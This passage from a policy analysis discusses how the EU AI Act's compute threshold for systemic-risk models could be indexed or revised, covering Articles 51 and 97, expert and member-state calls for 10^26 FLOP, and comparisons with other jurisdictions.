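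A ceiling would guard against the worst errors. For example, the law could stop the index from raising the threshold above a tenth of the largest training run that regulators have been able to check. If that run were Grok 4, the ceiling today would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, whatever the trend predicted. The threshold would then depend on a single model again, but only when the index would otherwise push it above the ceiling.

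### Whether companies could influence the series

No platform can change the EU's population, and even a very large merger has little effect on US national output. The AI series depend on far fewer companies, some of which would be subject to the threshold.

Suppose the index follows the geometric mean of the training compute of the ten largest models. If one company overstates a model's compute tenfold, the index rises by 26%, and measured growth of 4.5 times a year becomes about 5.7 times. A 26% rise is much smaller than the tenfold jump in a threshold tied only to the largest run, but it is more than GNP usually changes in five years.

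An error of that size could be accidental. Epoch AI expects its "confident" compute estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Independent errors partly cancel out across many models, but a shared error, such as a wrong assumption about how companies train their newest models, would not.

A price-performance index would depend heavily on NVIDIA, which received most of the money spent on AI chips from 2023 to 2025. NVIDIA has little reason to set its prices with an AI threshold in mind. The larger problem is that most of these chips have no official price, so Epoch AI uses reported deals, order values and executives' statements to estimate what buyers paid. For the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, Epoch AI estimates what the companies pay their manufacturers. Google also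 develops models above the EU threshold, so it would be supplying or withholding information for an index that applies to its own models.

The publisher can also shift the series by changing a definition. Epoch AI changed its definition of a frontier model in 2024 because the new one was simpler and less sensitive to outliers, and the measured growth rate rose noticeably. That was a reasonable decision for a research institute, but if a law had tied its threshold to "Epoch AI's growth rate", the threshold would have risen faster without any change in the models. A safer law would write the definition into the formula and have a public body calculate the result, with the power to demand training records from developers. Merger thresholds already use Department of Commerce figures, which don't depend on information from the merging companies.

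## Revising the number by delegated act or periodic review

The AI Act does not index its threshold. It leaves the timing and size of any change to the European Commission, which had not changed the figure of 10^25 by December 2026.

### What Article 51(3) requires

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary" for them "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission therefore has a duty to amend them, but it also decides when a change is necessary. The article sets no review date, growth rate or number of models that would trigger an amendment. By contrast, the Digital Services Act requires the Commission to adjust the user threshold once the EU's population has changed by 5%.

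The power extends beyond the compute figure to Article 51(1), the general test of high-impact capabilities, and lets the Commission add to the benchmarks and indicators for judging those capabilities. Article 51(1) contains no number, so the Commission could probably add one, such as a minimum score on a set of tests, but that would need agreed test methods. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked Europe's standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models.

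Article 97 lists the provisions that the Commission may amend or supplement by delegated act, and the list does not include the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64) or the duties in Article 55. The Commission can therefore change which models the law presumes to be in the systemic-risk category, but not the category's definition or the duties attached to it.

If the Commission does nothing, a member state can ask the EU's courts to rule its inaction unlawful. Sweden won such a case in 2015 over delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. The law in that case set a deadline of December 2013, which the Commission had plainly missed. Article 51(3) has no deadline, so a government would first have to persuade the court that a new threshold was necessary.

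### The procedure in Article 97

The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out how a change becomes law.

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state | None |
| Adoption | The Commission adopts the delegated act | None |
| Notification | The Commission sends the act to the European Parliament and the Council at the same time | As soon as it has adopted the act |
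| Objection | Parliament or the Council can reject the act | Three months, or six if either asks for more time |
| Entry into force | The new threshold becomes law if neither has objected | After the objection period, or earlier if both say they will not object |

If the Commission adopted a new threshold and sent it to both institutions on 1 March 2027, it could take effect at the start of June, or at the start of September if either institution asked for more time.

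Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can reject the act but not rewrite it. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. One or two governments therefore cannot block a change on their own.

The Commission's power to change the threshold by delegated act lasts for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on the power by about the start of November 2028, and the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this by about the start of May 2029. Either institution can also revoke it at any time. Revocation would leave existing delegated acts in force, so a threshold they had set would remain, but changing it again would require a new law.

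### What a delay costs

Suppose the Commission wants the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, and calculates the number from the largest run on the day it starts work. The largest run will keep growing before the number takes effect. This table assumes 15 new models a year in each order of magnitude of compute, as in earlier examples. The last column uses the slower pace of the largest known runs, which grew about tenfold in the three years to December 2026.

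| Time until the number takes effect | Growth of the largest run at 4.5 times a year | New models a year above the line | Growth at the pace of 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | None | 15 | None |
| 3 months | 1.5 times | 17 | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2.1 times | 20 | 1.5 times |
| 9 months | 3.1 times | 22 | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 4.5 times | 25 | 2.2 times |

The objection period takes three to six months, so a nine-month process would leave at least three months beforehand for drafting and consultation.

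These delays are tolerable. Even after nine months at the faster rate, the regulator would have about 7 more new models a year than it planned for. The Commission could avoid most of this error by setting the number for the date it expects the act to enter into force. Waiting three years to start the procedure would cause a much larger error, even at the slower rate.

The procedure limits how often the Commission can usefully revise the threshold. If the Commission adopted a new threshold every January and July, and Parliament or the Council extended the objection period each time, the January threshold would take effect in July, just as the Commission adopted its replacement. With yearly revisions, each threshold would be in force for at least six months before the Commission adopted the next one.

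### A formula in place of the number

The Commission could avoid repeating the procedure by adopting one delegated act that replaces the number with a formula, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest verified training run. It is unclear whether Article 51(3) allows this, and the Commission has never used the power.

The article refers to "thresholds", which do not have to be fixed numbers, so the wording leaves some room for a formula. A formula could keep the threshold in line with the state of the art better than occasional revisions.

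The arguments against it are stronger. Article 97 lets Parliament and the Council reject each change, but under a formula they would have only one chance to object, before anyone knew the later thresholds. The phrase "when necessary" also suggests that the Commission should assess the need for each change. When legislators wanted a formula in the Digital Services Act, they wrote it into the law themselves, and they still required a delegated act for each adjustment.

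A published schedule of numbers would be easier to defend. One delegated act could set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP from July 2027, 2 × 10^26 from January 2028 and 4 × 10^26 from July 2028. Parliament and the Council would see every number before deciding whether to object, and developers could plan more than a year ahead. But the schedule, like any fixed growth rate, could turn out to be wrong. If the largest runs grew only as fast as they did from 2023 to 2026, the last number would be almost twice as high as intended. The Commission could correct it with another delegated act, but would have to start early enough to allow for the objection period.

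### Calls for a higher line in 2025

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. The *Safety & Security Chapter* covers systemic-risk models, and the independent experts who led its drafting issued a statement the same day. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They thought the threshold might have been appropriate when the Act passed, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years.

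The experts had made an assumption about the number of companies, but their warning was about the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list in mid-2025 came from 12 companies, so by their measure the threshold was still working as expected. The number of companies can stay within the expected range while each one releases more models, which means more work for the companies and the regulator. But the number of companies alone did not show that the threshold was too low.

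The experts proposed four remedies, and only two of them would need a delegated act:

- raise the compute threshold;
- add thresholds based on other factors, such as capabilities;
- give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption;
- announce that enforcement will focus on risks specific to the most advanced models.

The last two would be quicker, but each has a drawback. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts, when it is hard to show that a model poses no systemic risk. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the planned model with existing ones. Enforcement priorities would not change a provider's legal duties, and the Commission could revise those priorities later.

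Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported on 30 July that France and Germany had also pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision too. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital rules.

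Under Article 51(3), the Commission could lawfully raise the threshold, as France and Germany wanted, only if the higher number also reflected the state of the art. Helping local companies was not a valid ground. By 2025 there was a good case that a higher threshold would reflect the state of the art, since the largest known training run was already about 50 times the existing one. But a government that wants to spare a particular company has a reason to ask for a threshold just above the compute used to train that company's largest model, wherever the frontier is.

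### The recommendation of 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the regulator can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, came out on 10 October 2025 and does not represent the Commission's position.

Forecasts by Kumar and Manning and by Epoch AI have the total number of models above 10^26 passing 20 during 2026, so that threshold would have suited this aim for only about a year. If the aim is 10 to 20 new models a year, the threshold would have lasted slightly longer, since Kumar and Manning's medians imply 17 new models in 2026 and 23 in 2027. Under either aim, the Commission would have needed another revision soon after the first.

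Erben and colleagues recommend a review twice a year, led by the regulator with advice from technical experts. Each review would consider how many models exceed the threshold, how much more capable recent models have become, and how far algorithms have improved.

At the end of 2026, the number of models above the threshold would have been a reason to raise it, and better algorithms a reason to lower it. The regulator therefore has to decide what the threshold is for before a review can set the number. Erben and colleagues want it to identify the leading models, and for that purpose the count matters most.

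Erben and colleagues also consider continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, and tentatively prefer it to relying on scheduled reviews alone. Companies can time their releases and announcements around a known review date, and an important change may happen just after a review ends. A permanent team could respond at any time and would build expertise, but it would need more staff and developers would have less warning. The two approaches can be combined, with a permanent team collecting evidence throughout the year and the regulator normally changing the number only on set dates. Erben and colleagues would also allow emergency changes after an unexpected breakthrough.

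Better data would help in either case. Erben and colleagues note that the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document its training compute and share it with the AI Office on request. The AI Office can therefore ask about models on either side of the threshold, which would show how many models a lower or higher number would cover in the EU. Measuring algorithmic progress is harder. One method is to train a model with and without a given technique and compare the results, but this is extremely expensive for the largest models. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could fund some of these experiments.

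Erben and colleagues argue that revising the threshold would be useless if companies stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones with little extra compute. Capabilities would then rise while training compute hardly changed, and no compute threshold could separate the leading models from older ones. They saw no sign of this in 2025. GPT-5 is a reason to keep watching for it, though the additional training behind that model also counts towards the EU's compute total.

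### No change by December 2026

The Commission did not adopt the study's recommendation. Its priorities for 2026 focused on procedural rules for general-purpose models, regulatory sandboxes (supervised environments for testing AI) and the AI Office's role in market surveillance, according to MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to do so and tens more models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

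Legislators then could have changed the threshold themselves when they amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026. They left Article 51 unchanged, and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text shows that they revised Article 97 only to add two new powers. The Commission's power over the compute threshold keeps the same five-year term and objection period.

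Under one of its new powers, the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 to specify which high-risk AI systems can have lighter duties because other EU laws already protect people equally well. Legislators could have set a similar deadline for reviewing the compute threshold in the same regulation, but they left the timing to the Commission.

The regulation also did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe confirms. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million. Crossing the threshold therefore has much larger financial consequences than it did when the chairs of the code of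 practice asked for a revision.

The regulator was still small, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The chairs had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, or about one per staff member. With a threshold of 10^26, there would be about two staff for each new model. These ratios are only a rough guide to workload, because not all of the models are available in the EU and the staff have other work. The 2026 regulation added to that work by making the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems that companies build on their own models. It also requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources.

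The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. These questions show that the AI Office was treating some models as systemic-risk models, but they don't show that the Commission had designated any by its own decision, because providers must themselves notify the Commission when a model exceeds the compute threshold.

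After incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesperson said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such incidents may make it politically harder to raise the threshold, since a higher number can look like weaker supervision. But they are weak evidence for where the threshold should be, because models from the leading companies are the most likely to remain covered at 10^26, and the Commission can designate any that fall below it.

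### Review duties in other jurisdictions

The US executive order on AI of October 2023 required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report, and to update the definition regularly as needed. Until the Secretary issued a definition, the threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so there is no long record of how regular updates would have worked.

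California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent developments and recommend whether to update this definition. The department cannot change the number itself, so the legislature would have to amend the law.

New York legislators also put numbers in the statute when they passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. South Korea's AI law instead leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which the government can amend without passing a new law. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations.

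California has a fixed date for review but no quick way to act on the result. The EU can act fairly quickly, but no date is set for its review. The Commission could easily combine the two without new powers. It could publish an assessment every year, with a proposed number or its reasons for keeping the old one, and use Article 97 if it wanted a change.

### Whether to rely on judgement

Judgement's main advantage is that it lets regulators respond to evidence that no formula includes. Suppose the AI Office tests ten models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and finds that none gives meaningful help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It could raise the threshold and focus on larger models. If three of the ten gave serious help, it could keep the threshold where it was or lower it. An index based on training compute would raise the threshold by the same amount in both cases.

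Judgement also helps when the field changes unexpectedly. Erben and colleagues write that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before companies began releasing models that specialise in reasoning. A formula written then would have reflected the older way of training models. Similarly, the largest known training runs have grown slowly since early 2025, and a regulator could have noticed this and stopped raising the threshold.

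The EU's record is the best evidence against relying on judgement alone. By December 2026, the Commission had held the power for more than two years. It had still not proposed a higher threshold, although experts it had appointed, two of the largest member states and a study for its own science service had all supported one. It may have had good reasons to wait, since it could enforce the rules only from August 2026 and information from providers should give it a better basis for choosing a number. But it has not set a date for deciding, so developers cannot tell whether it has rejected a change or postponed one.

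Bank regulators have had similar trouble. The Federal Reserve promised in 2015 to review its coefficients periodically but did not propose changing them until 2026. The Basel Committee, which must review its method every three years, has done so and changed the indicators several times. A required review date makes the regulator reconsider the number, though it does not guarantee a change.

Lobbying is a risk under any design, because companies can try to influence even the choice of an index or the data behind it. The risk is greater when regulators choose a new number at each review, because companies get another chance to argue for a number that suits them. The Federal Reserve's compromise over the starting year in its 2026 proposal shows that members of a regulator's board can also bargain over a number. Publishing the threshold's aim in advance would make such bargaining easier to see.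 For example, if the Commission had said that it wanted to cover 10 to 20 new models a year, outsiders could check whether a proposed number was likely to do that.

Developers also have to plan around a threshold that may change while they are training a model. Erben and colleagues estimate that companies plan infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training and that training takes another 2 to 6 months, so the whole process can take 5 to 18 months. The objection period normally gives them only 3 to 6 months' notice of a new threshold.

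Raising the threshold does little harm to a developer in this position. It may have spent money preparing for duties that no longer apply, but it can release its model with fewer legal requirements than it expected. Lowering the threshold is more disruptive. Suppose a developer starts a six-month training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP in January, when the threshold is 10^25. In February the Commission adopts a threshold of 5 × 10^24, which takes effect in May. The developer now has to notify the Commission and prepare for safety evaluations, incident reporting and stronger security, none of which it had planned for when training began.

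The Commission could reduce this problem by giving providers of models already in training a few extra months to comply after it lowers the threshold. It should not exempt those models permanently, because it would usually lower the threshold on evidence that models of that size are dangerous. In an emergency, it could designate an individual model, which requires neither a delegated act nor an objection period.

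Raising the threshold to 10^26 at the end of 2026 would end the presumption for about 53 existing models worldwide, some with many users, based on Kumar and Manning's medians. A delegated act could apply the new number only to models released after it takes effect, which would keep the older ones under supervision but save the AI Office less work. The Commission could also let the presumption lapse and designate the few older models that still worry it, provided it checks them before the change.
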